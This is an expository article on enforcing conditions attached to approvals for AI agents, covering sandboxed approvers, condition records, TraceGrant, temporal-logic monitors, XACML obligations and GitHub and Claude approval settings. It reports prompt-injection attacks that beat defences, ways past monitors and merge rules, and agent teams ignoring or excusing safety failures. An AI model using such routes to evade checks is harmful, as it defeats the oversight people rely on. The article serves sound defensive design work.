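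People approve fewer bad requests when they can see which restriction applies and what the action would do. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. For instance, an agent asked to send an approved auditor a file it had built from data the user wanted kept private. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt accepted 55.0% of the forbidden requests, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the restriction, the exact action and its combined effect. Volunteers who saw the same facts in a plain chronological log accepted 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from having the information, and the difference between the two formats could be chance. Volunteers with more information also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 85.8%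 compared with 91.7%.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitoring program that returns "unknown", a separate result from "violation", when its records are incomplete. An approver could refuse a request if the result is "violation" and, if it is "unknown", wait until someone fills in the missing records.

An approver can often find the missing fact about a computer command by running it in a copy of the workspace. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that does this. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there with the network disconnected, and records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and what it tried to send. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent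 why, so that the agent can try something safer.

The text of a command can hide a great deal. The same instruction to clear out old build files might delete a temporary folder in one project and all the source code in another, depending on a file that the command reads. Wu and colleagues tested this with 102 dangerous tasks, in which an innocent-looking tool secretly damaged a file. Each had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They gave the same approver different information:

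| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a command's effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, though the difference was only four tasks. With predictions, the approver still blocked most of the harmless commands because it was left unsure. Seeing the actual effects removed nearly all of those false alarms, but it did not make up for poor judgment. A weaker approver that saw the effects also blocked far fewer harmless commands, but it let through somewhat more harm than before.

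Caper also did better than six existing systems, whose harm rates on the same dangerous tasks ranged from 35.3% to 94.1%. On SABER, a separate set of 682 coding tasks, Caper's rate was 6.7%, against 14.8% to 21.2% for the others. Caper added about half a second to each command it allowed. The six systems did not include Codex's automatic reviewer, because most of these harms would stay inside Codex's sandbox.

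One of the six, YoloFS, comes close to a follow-up condition. It runs the command, shows the agent what changed and leaves the agent to undo any damage. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm. In the other 36 it undid nothing, even though it had been shown the changes, and 33 ended in harm. YoloFS normally has a person review the changes before they become final, and Wu and colleagues measured the state before that review, so the full system may do better. On SABER, YoloFS did no better than no approval at all, partly because an agent can't recall a password once it has sent it, which makes r zero in the cost test.

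Caper covers only shell commands. It runs each one in a copy and observes it once, so a program that detects the sandbox or delays its damage could get past it. Wu and colleagues did not test such attacks. Discarding the copy cannot undo anything that reaches the outside world, so Caper disconnects the network.

A payment to a supplier is an effect of that kind. The finance agent can't send $40,000 in a copy of the world to see whether the goods arrive. It can have someone verify the bank account before it decides, but it can't get a delivery receipt for goods that haven't been delivered. If it grants the advance, it has to do so on the condition that the receipt follows.

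## Writing a condition so that a program can check it

Suppose the finance agent grants the advance and replies, "Fine, as long as the account is checked." A colleague would probably know what that meant or ask, but a payment program can't act on it because the reply leaves out which account to check, what counts as a check, who has to make it, and what happens if nobody does. A condition record stores those answers in separate fields that a program can read.

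### From a sentence to a record

The first field specifies the act covered, which is one payment of $40,000 for purchase order 552 to the supplier's account ending in 4471. If the record covered "payments to this supplier", passing the check once could also allow a second payment to a different account.

The next field is the test, which must evaluate to true or false. "The account is checked" could mean that someone looked up the number, phoned the supplier or asked the bank. "The bank has confirmed within the past seven days that this account belongs to the supplier" is much less ambiguous.

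The record then lists who must meet the condition and who enforces it. Here an accounts clerk has to get the bank's confirmation, and the payment program holds the money until the confirmation arrives. The deadline is the moment the payment leaves. The evidence field requires the bank's own reply, because a message from the purchasing agent that reads "account checked" is only a self-attestation.

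The last two choices are what happens if the deadline passes and who may waive the condition. The requester should never be able to waive its own condition. A status field tracks the condition, which is pending before its duty begins, active while the duty runs, and finally met, lapsed or waived.

These are the full records for the three conditions on the advance, which the finance agent approves on 1 March:

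| Field | Bank account | Reserve | Delivery receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act covered | One payment of $40,000 for order 552, to the account ending 4471 | The same payment | The same payment |
| Test | The bank has confirmed within the past 7 days that the account belongs to the supplier | The reserve account's available balance is above $100,000 | A receipt lists every item on order 552 |
| Who owes the duty | Accounts clerk | Treasurer | Purchasing agent |
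| Enforcer | Payment program | Treasury program | Accounts manager |
| Deadline | Before the payment leaves, and by 15 March | From the moment the payment leaves until it settles | 14 days after the payment leaves |
| Evidence accepted | The bank's reply to the payment program's query | The bank's balance feed | A receipt signed by warehouse staff and filed under the order |
| On expiry or failure | Withhold the payment; the purchasing agent must ask again | Cancel the transfer if the bank still can; otherwise alert the treasurer | Refuse the purchasing agent's next advance; start a claim against the supplier |
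| Who may waive | Nobody | Finance director | Finance director |
| Status on 1 March | Active | Pending | Pending |

Filling in the fields means deciding what the original wording left open. "Within 14 days" could run from the approval, the payment or the settlement. This record counts from the payment, so a program has to fill in the date after the payment is made. If the money leaves on 3 March, the receipt is due by the end of 17 March. Under the test, the receipt also has to list every item, so the condition remains unmet if only 80 of 100 pumps arrive.

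### Permissions with strings attached

Computer scientists have been attaching duties to permissions since at least the 1980s. Minsky and Lockman (1985), in *Ensuring Integrity by Adding Obligations to Privileges*, called the result "permissions with strings attached". Their scheme had deadlines and covered duties both to act and to refrain from acting. Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi point out in *Obligations and Their Interaction with Programs* (2007) that it didn't track partial progress. Their example is a buyer who owes $10 and pays in instalments. A program that looks for a single $10 payment would never find one, so the program needs to store the remaining debt instead. Similarly, if the supplier ships the pumps in two batches, the receipt record has to store how many are still to be delivered.

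Most of the fields in the table appear in *On the Modeling and Analysis of Obligations*, where Irwin, Yu and Winsborough (2006) describe a duty by the person who owes it, the action, the things it acts on, and a time window. The duty is pending at first. It is fulfilled if the person performs it within the window and violated if the window closes first. A duty is invalid if its window had already closed when the system assigned it. They treat the deadline as essential because without one, nobody could ever say that the person has failed.

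Irwin and colleagues also argue that a system shouldn't assign a duty to someone who won't have permission to carry it out. If every duty can be carried out, any violation is the fault of whoever owed the duty. Before attaching the receipt condition, the finance agent should therefore confirm that the purchasing agent can file documents under order 552. This check is easy to overlook when one agent sets duties for another whose permissions it can't see.

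*The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) covers conditions that hold during use more fully. Older access-control systems typically checked a user once, then let the access continue. In usage control, a program can check again during the access and end it if something changes. There are three kinds of requirement to check. Authorizations depend on who the user is and what they want to use. Obligations are things the user must do, such as filling in a form before reading a document or keeping an advertisement open while logged in. Park and Sandhu use "conditions" to mean facts about the surroundings, such as the time of day or the load on the system.

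The bank confirmation fits Park and Sandhu's model as an obligation checked before use, and the reserve balance roughly fits as a condition checked during use. The receipt doesn't fit, because a footnote excludes duties that affect only future requests, such as a monthly report that a subscriber must file to keep using a digital library. That exclusion makes sense in a model for deciding whether to allow the current use, but it leaves out the receipt, which is the condition on the advance most likely to lapse.

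Munindar Singh, a computer scientist who studies multi-agent systems, started from promises between agents instead of permissions. In his account of commitments, a debtor promises a creditor to bring something about if a trigger occurs. In the receipt example, the purchasing agent is the debtor, the company is the creditor, and the payment is the trigger. The commitment takes effect when the trigger occurs and normally ends when the debtor keeps or breaks it. The creditor can also release the debtor, so the finance director, who acts for the company, can waive the receipt, but the purchasing agent cannot.

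The "on expiry" field has a counterpart in philosophy called a contrary-to-duty obligation, which is what someone owes after breaking an earlier duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of a library book that ought to be returned by the due date, with a fine if it isn't. People who write rules for computers often leave out such obligations, perhaps because they assume the program will follow the rules. Dougherty and colleagues point out that video rental shops set late fees in advance because they expect some customers to be late.

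### How TraceGrant keeps a ledger of duties

*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system close to a set of condition records for AI agents. The system mainly addresses prompt injection, but it also checks that an agent has done everything it was supposed to do. In the paper's running example, a user asks an agent to find out who owns a project and send that person a report. The agent has to look up the recipient in shared files, where an attacker may have planted a different address.

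1. Before the agent reads any outside material, a language model turns the request into a contract with four parts. MAY lists the permitted actions and how often the agent can take them. MUST lists the required steps and their order. BIND sets out where each important value, such as the recipient's address, may come from. VERIFY lists what has to be true after an action.
2. An ordinary program looks for mistakes in the contract, such as two steps that each wait for the other or a recipient with no permitted source. If it finds any, the contract never takes effect.
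3. A ledger tracks each required step. A step is PENDING while it waits for earlier ones, ACTIVE once it can go ahead, and VERIFIED when evidence supports it. It is WAIVED if an exemption written into the contract applies.
4. The agent looks up the project's owner. The result counts as evidence only if the step is ACTIVE and the result came from the right tool, answered the right query, has the right type and meets the contract's other requirements for that record. The agent can still read anything else it finds, but can't use it to choose the recipient.
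5. The agent proposes to send the report. If the proposal fits the contract and the evidence, a program issues a permit for that exact action, which works once.
6. After the tool runs, a program compares what it did with the permit and with VERIFY. The step becomes VERIFIED only if they match. The system accepts the agent's claim to have finished only when every mandatory step is VERIFIED or WAIVED.

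On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks, attackers reached their goal in 9.64% of 949 cases when the agent had no defence and in none when it used TraceGrant. On the 400 cases of Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 85% to zero. With TraceGrant, the agent completed 80.7% of AgentDojo tasks when there was no attack, down from 85.3%, and the average run took about 30 seconds instead of 23.

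In another experiment, Liao and colleagues made tools fail, act on the wrong inputs or leave work half done, to see whether the system would accept a false claim that the task was complete. The full system accepted none of these claims, while a version that marked each step as done as soon as the tool call went out accepted 58.2% of them. A payment program would make the same mistake if it closed the bank-account condition when it sent its query instead of when the bank replied.

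Attackers who knew how TraceGrant worked succeeded in 2 of 100 attempts. In the first successful attack, the user asked the agent to pay a bill saved in a file where the attacker had changed the account number. The file was the permitted source, so the false number passed every check. The bank-account record therefore requires the bank's reply, because an invoice can show which account the supplier supposedly wants but not who owns it.

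In the second, a landlord's notice announced a new rent. The contract controlled where the amount could come from but omitted the recipient, an optional input to the payment tool, and the attacker changed it. Liao and colleagues had earlier compared all 97 of their generated contracts with handwritten versions and found none too permissive, so the people who wrote those versions had apparently missed the recipient too. The "act covered" field has to include every input that can change where the money goes, even optional ones.

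TraceGrant would handle the delivery receipt less well, because it has no status for a missed deadline. If the purchasing agent never filed the receipt, the step would be ACTIVE on day 15, as it was on day 2. Liao and colleagues leave long-running tasks and delayed effects to future work. The WAIVED status is also narrow, because someone has to foresee the exemption when writing the contract, and the finance director may want to waive the receipt for a reason nobody foresaw.

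### Writing conditions in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for exact statements about the order and timing of events. It works on a log, a list of events with the time of each. A few symbols are enough for the conditions on the advance:

- □ means "at every point in the log"
- ◆ means "now or at some earlier point"
- ◇ means "now or at some later point"
- ∀ means "for every"
- → means "if the left side is true, so is the right side"

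A time range after ◆ or ◇ limits how far to look. The bank-account condition becomes:

□ ∀p, a. (pay(p, a) → ◆[0, 7 days] confirmed(a))

In words, whenever any payment p goes to any account a, the bank must have confirmed account a within the previous seven days. The receipt condition looks forward instead:

□ ∀p, a. (pay(p, a) → ◇[0, 14 days] receipt(p))

Whenever payment p goes out, a receipt for payment p must follow within 14 days.

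Suppose the bank confirms account 4471 on 1 March, the payment goes to that account on 3 March, and the warehouse's receipt arrives on 16 March. Both formulas hold. If the payment went to account 4472 instead, the first formula would fail because the bank confirmed a different account. It would also fail if the payment went out on 10 March, when the confirmation would be nine days old. If the receipt arrived on 18 March, the second formula would fail because the receipt would be a day late.

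A program can evaluate the first formula when the purchasing agent tries to pay, because the log already contains everything it needs. It can't evaluate the second until later. Dougherty and colleagues define a duty as discharged once every possible continuation of events would satisfy it, and as violated once none would. On 5 March, with no receipt yet, the duty is neither discharged nor violated. Without the 14-day limit, it could stay that way forever, because a receipt could always arrive later.

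### Five general rules on recorded agent runs

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested backward-looking formulas on records of what agents had done. They used runs from AgentDojo and 483 attacks from STAC, a collection in which harmless-looking tool calls lead up to a harmful one. An existing program, MonPoly, checked the STAC logs against the formulas, with no agent running.

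Their five general rules all require an earlier approval before a risky action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- operating a device or changing its settings

The researchers sorted tools into these groups by keywords in their names, such as "delete" or "transfer".

The rules flagged the harmful step in 71.8% of the STAC attacks. On AgentDojo, they flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in runs with GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because making payments is a banking agent's normal work.

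The 70.1% is the rules' recall on AgentDojo. Their precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, depends on how common attacks are. If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, the same recall and false-alarm rate would produce about 7 correct alerts and 290 false ones in every thousand runs, a precision of around 2%. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking actions. The precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.84 that they report measure how well the keywords sorted 54 tools into groups.

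Much of the trouble comes from the records. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs examined contained an approval, so the rule "no transfer without approval" flagged every transfer. Nobody could have approved anything, because the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark where users keep talking to the agent, users clearly gave permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. Adding an approval field to a log therefore helps little if nobody has a chance to approve anything.

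### Tying an approval to its object and time

The general rules also accept too much as approval. They don't check what an approval was for, so permission to delete one file would also cover deleting another later in the same run. The first version of the rules in the study treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an approval, which was meant to catch "acknowledge" but also matched "slack". Adding someone to Slack, the workplace chat service, then counted as approval for every risky action that followed. After the researchers fixed this bug, detection in the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%.

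The AgentDojo records contain no approvals, so Kekatos and colleagues couldn't test a rule that ties each approval to a particular payment. They tested a related rule that flags a transfer only if its payee hasn't already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. In the banking tasks, false alarms fell from 11 of 25 harmless runs to 6, while the detection rate fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. That sample is small, but across 700 harmless banking runs with various models, the change removed 75 false alarms and added none.

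At first, one planted line that looked like account data hid 94% of the attacks the payee rule had caught. The researchers then required the payee to appear in the result of a lookup the agent had actually made, and the trick stopped working altogether. It might still work for an attacker who could forge the lookup or take over the tool that answers it.

Time limits matter because an old approval may no longer reflect the facts. In a log the researchers invented, consent to export data lasted 24 hours. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. This confirms that a formula can express the limit, but because the log was invented, the test doesn't measure how often stale approvals cause harm.

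To make such rules testable, Kekatos and colleagues propose that agent logs record twelve fields for every event, including the time, the object, the recipient, the source of the data and an approval ID. The approval ID could connect each logged payment to its condition records. Even with all twelve fields, their five rules would check only earlier events. None of them is like the receipt formula, so the study provides no evidence on how well programs catch missed follow-up duties.

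### Choosing between text, records and formulas

Free text can express any condition and takes almost no effort to write, but the agent has to remember and obey it. Liao and colleagues gave the agent a written plan with no program to enforce it. The agent completed 84.0% of tasks, slightly more than with the full system, but it broke the task's requirements in 42.4% of runs, compared with none under the full system. If the requirements are the reason for granting the approval, the small gain in completed tasks doesn't justify the violations.

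A structured record is enough for most conditions, including all three on the advance. Ordinary software can find every overdue receipt without temporal logic. Temporal logic formulas are more useful for a rule that applies to thousands of approvals or connects several events, such as "no new advance to a supplier while a receipt is overdue". Ordinary code could enforce that rule too, but someone would have to write and check it again for each system. A formula also has only one meaning, while two language models might well disagree about whether "the account is checked". When Kekatos and colleagues ran their STAC rules through other monitoring programs, including one built independently on a different method, each flagged the same 347 attacks.

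The finance agent can write the condition as a sentence and have a language model draft the record from it, as TraceGrant does with its contracts. A program should then reject any record that has an empty field, a deadline in the past or an enforcer that doesn't exist. The conditional-approval tool in Canale's experiment checked only that the condition field contained some text, so "fine, as long as the account is checked" would have passed. Storing the original sentence is still useful, because a person deciding on a waiver may need to know what the condition was for.

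### Conditions that need judgment

A program has no obvious way to check a condition such as "use reasonable care in choosing the supplier." An event log can show that the purchasing agent opened three quotes, but not whether the agent thought about them. Kekatos and colleagues found a similar limit when they applied their rules to R-Judge, a set of agent records in which the harm often lies in what the agent writes, such as bad advice or private information. The rules caught only 23.6% of the unsafe records.

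One response is to replace the vague duty with specific ones, such as getting three quotes and searching a fraud register. A program can check these, but an agent that knows the list may do only what is on it. It might collect two absurdly high quotes to make its preferred supplier look cheap.

A better approach uses two tests and leaves the cases that neither settles to a person. For duties whose timing a program can't fully monitor, Dougherty and colleagues similarly derive a looser condition, whose failure proves that the duty was broken, and a stricter one, whose success proves that it was met. For reasonable care, the company could decide that paying a supplier on the fraud register always fails, and that renewing a contract with a supplier that has delivered on time for three years always passes. Unlike those derived conditions, these tests rest on the company's judgment, and someone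 will occasionally have to revise them.

For everything else, the record should name a person to make the judgment and set a deadline. The test then becomes "the head of purchasing has recorded a decision that the choice was reasonable", and a program can check that the decision exists, is positive and arrived on time. A language model could make a first assessment, but the record should show that a model made it. If nobody is willing to make the judgment, the finance agent should treat "use reasonable care" as advice and decide whether it would still approve the payment without that condition.

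## Choosing who enforces each condition

The condition records for the supplier advance list a payment program, a treasury program and an accounts manager as enforcers, but not the finance agent that granted the advance or the purchasing agent that requested it. The choice depends on what each candidate can see and what it can stop.

### Five possible enforcers

| Enforcer | What it can see | What it can stop | How it tends to fail |
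|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | Its own work, often in more detail than anyone else | Its own next step | Skips or misreports a condition that slows it down |
| Approver | The request and the evidence that came with it | The approval, and perhaps later ones | Has no further contact with the act after answering |
| Second agent | Whatever its harness supplies | Whatever its harness lets it block | Misreads the evidence, or falls for misleading text |
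| Fixed program at the point of action | The exact act and any data connected to it | That act, before it happens | Misses whatever its rules or data leave out |
| Person | Almost anything, given time to look | Whatever their job gives them authority over | Gets tired or busy and stops looking |

The requester should usually check its own work first, because that takes little effort and catches honest mistakes. Its check shouldn't be the only one, which is why Fannie Mae checks a sample of loans that lenders have already reviewed.

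The approver at least knows why it attached the condition, so the finance agent might realize that a receipt for spare parts doesn't cover an order for pumps. But the finance agent doesn't control the money, and on day 14 it will do nothing unless the harness gives it the record.

A second agent can read evidence that is too irregular for a fixed program, such as a delivery note in the supplier's own format. But the program applies the same test every time, even when the purchasing agent gives a persuasive reason for not meeting the condition.

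The payment program is the natural choice to enforce the condition on the bank account. It holds the money, receives the account number in the payment order and can query the bank. The finance agent could query the bank too, but it would then depend on the payment program to wait for the answer before paying.

The treasury program enforces the reserve condition because it receives the bank's balance feed while the transfer is pending. It has less power than the payment program because it can cancel the transfer only while the bank still allows cancellation.

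A program can notice a missing receipt, but somebody has to find out whether the supplier is late or has disappeared, and decide whether to start a claim. The accounts manager is well suited to this. The company also has to let the manager block the purchasing agent's next advance, because otherwise the manager can only send reminders.

### The XACML rule for obligations

XACML, a language for access rules from the standards body OASIS, separates the approver from the enforcer. A policy decision point evaluates the rules and returns "Permit" or "Deny". A policy enforcement point guards the resource, requests the decision and carries it out. The response may include obligations, which are operations the enforcement point is to perform along with enforcing the decision, such as logging the access.

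Under OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), if a "Permit" comes with obligations, the enforcement point may permit the act "only if it understands and it can and will discharge those obligations". A payment program instructed to confirm a bank account must therefore withhold the money if it doesn't recognize the instruction, has no connection to the bank, or has a connection but won't use it.

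This rule would have prevented the failure in which the finance agent wrote its conditions in a rationale and the payment tool acted only on the word "approved". If the conditions had arrived as obligations, a tool that couldn't interpret them would not have paid the $40,000. XACML also has a category called advice, which the enforcement point may ignore, so whoever writes the policy must decide which instructions are binding.

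Before it releases the money, the payment program can create a receipt record with the due date and the accounts manager's name. No program can guarantee on the day of payment that the purchasing agent will file the receipt two weeks later, but the rule works if it only requires the payment program to create the record.

The standard also defines a permit-biased enforcement point, which allows access on every answer except "Deny". It would let a payment through even if it couldn't carry out the attached obligations. This seems to conflict with a draft of the standard, quoted on the OASIS mailing list, that required enforcement points to deny access in that case. A company that buys an XACML product should find out what the product does when it can't carry out an obligation.

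Even when an enforcement point is strict, the approver may not find out that an approved action was blocked. A reply in OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, a mailing-list thread from 2012, explains that an enforcement point that can't comply acts as if the answer were "Deny", while the decision itself remains "Permit". Unless somebody adds a message back to the decision point, the finance agent's log could show an approved advance that the payment program never sent.

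### Approving code with comments

Many programmers have long faced the same problem in code review. On GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, a programmer proposes a change by opening a pull request. Reviewers comment on it and can approve it, and someone then merges it into the main version. The project can set rules that block the merge until the pull request has enough approvals or passes automated tests.

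Reviewers often approve pull requests with comments such as "fine once you add a test for empty orders", which saves a second round of review. GitHub counts the approval immediately, whether or not the author ever adds the test, so the author, who requested the approval, is the only one enforcing the condition.

Two optional settings help. The first dismisses stale approvals. According to GitHub, if a project requires reviews and turns this on, a new commit (a saved set of edits) that changes the code cancels the approval, and someone has to review and approve the pull request again. The second blocks the merge until every comment thread has been marked as resolved, and the pull request's author can mark them.

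| Settings | Author adds the test | Author ignores the comment | Author marks it resolved without adding the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Can merge | Can merge | Can merge |
| Stale approvals dismissed | Needs a new approval | Can merge | Can merge |
| Comments must be resolved | Can merge after resolving the comment | Blocked | Can merge |
| Both | Needs a new approval and must resolve the comment | Blocked | Can merge |

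Dismissing stale approvals works well for its intended purpose, stopping authors from adding unreviewed code. It is a poor way to enforce a comment, however, because an author who adds the requested test has to wait for another approval but could have merged without it. Even with both settings on, an author can avoid the condition by clicking "resolve". If the test matters, the reviewer should withhold approval until it is added.

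Since August 2026, users who resolve a comment from Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, have been able to give a reason: "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". GitHub (2026) presents these reasons as feedback for its product team. An author who chooses "Won't fix" may have a good reason, but has in effect waived a condition on their own pull request without anyone else's agreement.

GitHub tightened its stale-approval rules in 2023. It began to dismiss approvals in some cases where the common starting point of the two branches had changed, because the reviewer may have approved a different set of changes. It also stopped combining approvals across pull requests, which had let people merge into a protected branch without an approved pull request (GitHub, 2023).

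### Copilot as reviewer and approver

In September 2026 Copilot began including in every review an assessment of whether the pull request was ready to approve. This assessment doesn't count toward a project's approval requirements. Administrators can also let Copilot submit approvals that do count, and can limit them to certain file paths. Copilot's ability to approve is off by default, and new commits dismiss its approval as they would a person's, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

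Ten days later, GitHub gave Copilot a way to follow up on its own comments. When the author pushes a new commit, Copilot reviews the pull request again, resolves the comments that the commit addressed and leaves the others open. GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) adds that Copilot can now run builds and tests during a review, so it doesn't have to rely on reading the code. Having the agent that raised the problem check the fix is better than leaving the author to decide. GitHub doesn't report how often Copilot resolves a comment that the commit didn't properly address.

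Copilot can also write and fix the code under review. GitHub's *Easily apply Copilot code review feedback with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a button that sends Copilot's review comments to Copilot's coding agent to fix. Copilot also reviews pull requests that this agent wrote. Agent Merge, a preview feature that GitHub (2026) announced in September, prepares a pull request for merging by dealing with review feedback, failed checks and conflicts with other changes.

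One product can write a change, review it, fix the problems it finds and mark them resolved. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, but the author and reviewer accounts can run on the same model, so that rule alone doesn't guarantee an independent reviewer.

### Claude Approvals

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced that Claude could review pull requests, fix them and approve those that a team's policy allows. Osmani's *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026) explains that Claude Ship divides the work between named agents: a reviewer, a "steward" that follows up on an open pull request, and Claude Approvals. The team uses GitHub's branch rules and, optionally, a policy file to decide what may merge.

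Each rule in the policy file covers part of the code and sets how many people must approve a change and whether Claude may approve it too. A policy might require two people for billing code and one for test data after the automated review passes. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains that the system reads the policy from the project's main branch and applies the strictest matching rule. A pull request therefore can't loosen the policy that applies to it. Osmani adds that `/ship`, a command that lets Claude handle the follow-up work on a pull request, won't commit pending changes to files that set rules, so a person has to commit those.

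A rule can also have a condition based on facts, such as the number of lines changed, or on a model's answer to a question, such as how risky the change is. A condition can't use the results of automated tests, so a team that wants "Claude may approve if the tests pass" has to make the tests a separate required check in GitHub. If the team forgets, a change that fails its tests could still merge.

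The Claude Approvals check itself blocks a merge only if the team has set GitHub to require it, and it normally doesn't block merges in "observe mode", which teams use to try out a policy. If GitHub doesn't require the check, an author can merge a pull request even when the check reports that it still needs another person. Claude Approvals can still approve pull requests in that case, but only GitHub can enforce conditions on a merge.

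Anthropic warns of other ways for a pull request to merge when nobody but its author has looked at it:

- The author can count as one of the required people, so a rule that asks for one person may not require anyone else.
- If a rule asks for no people, a pull request from a bot can merge without any person having seen it.
- Claude's approval can satisfy a GitHub rule that requires one approval.
- A rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

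These are documented settings, and some teams will want them for trivial changes. But a manager who sees "one approval required" in GitHub could easily assume a second person has read the code.

GitLab, a competing site, handles one kind of missing information more cautiously. If a policy depends on a security scanner that the project hasn't enabled, GitLab can't evaluate the policy, so it requires the policy's approvals. This is close to the XACML rule, because an enforcer that can't run a check doesn't treat the check as passed.

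### People compared with an automated check

People are poor at repetitive checks, so putting a person in the enforcer field isn't necessarily the safe choice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial with 1,053 paid testers, who used the company's coding agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

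Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a model checks each tool call and blocks risky ones. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode caught 937, or 89%. The results overlapped as follows:

| | Tester caught it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode caught it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Requiring both the testers and auto mode to approve would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught only from 937 to 943, with a great many interruptions. The testers also got worse with repetition, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

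Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and testers who have no stake in the code may be less careful than its owners. But Anthropic's data from real use show a similar result. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the manual group may have done riskier work.

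The trial tested quick answers to routine prompts, and people seem to do better with larger and rarer decisions. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The difference suggests that users read plans more carefully, although a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous. An accounts manager who sees two overdue receipts a month can probably judge them better than a programmer can judge a hundred prompts a day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

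Automated reviewers must also handle prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to try 72 such attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded with no reviewer and 5.83% with Codex's Auto-review, so Auto-review stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Auto mode's effect is hard to measure from these tests because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models without it. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results.

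### Giving one agent the responsibility

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that making everyone responsible for a condition, in the hope that somebody will notice a lapse, works badly for AI agents. They compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight coders running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

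The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but it couldn't do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 a patient on average. The agents had to choose which goal to give up. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6, and there was almost none with Sonnet 4.6.

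The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't assume that a better model will fix the problem, or that a team that behaves well on one job will do so on the next.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and so less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover this, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or treat it as somebody else's job. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovery and attempted repair statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap. The link was much weaker in the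 news task.

Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better than having agents review each other's work, giving the reviewers safety instructions, or telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety. Those other measures didn't reliably help. In the sepsis task, a safety lead raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Adding a safety document written by the manager raised the gain to 32 points and made results more consistent across models.

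Only Claude models took part, and another Claude model labeled the agents' behavior. The safety lead was also protecting a broad goal, whereas a condition record specifies one check and its deadline. Still, the experiment is a good reason to put a single name in the enforcer field. Entering "the finance team" could leave the receipt in the same position as the sepsis patients. The experiment also supports giving the enforcer the power to act, since the lead could change other agents' work as well as complain about it.

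### Separating the approver from the enforcer

The main reason to separate approval from enforcement is that they need different abilities. The finance agent can weigh a supplier's reasons for wanting money early, while the payment program can hold the money. Separation also makes one mistake less likely to defeat both steps. If somebody persuades the finance agent that an account is genuine, the payment program still waits for the bank to confirm it. Access-control designers also support this kind of division, and an OASIS specification uses XACML obligations to assign certain duties to different parties.

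The most obvious drawback of separation is delay. If the supplier's $500 discount ends today and the bank replies tomorrow, the company loses the discount on an advance that may have been safe. Separation also means the enforcer may not know why the condition was attached. The accounts manager might accept a receipt for 100 pumps without knowing that the finance agent was worried about a particular model. The record can prevent that only if the finance agent put the model number in the test.

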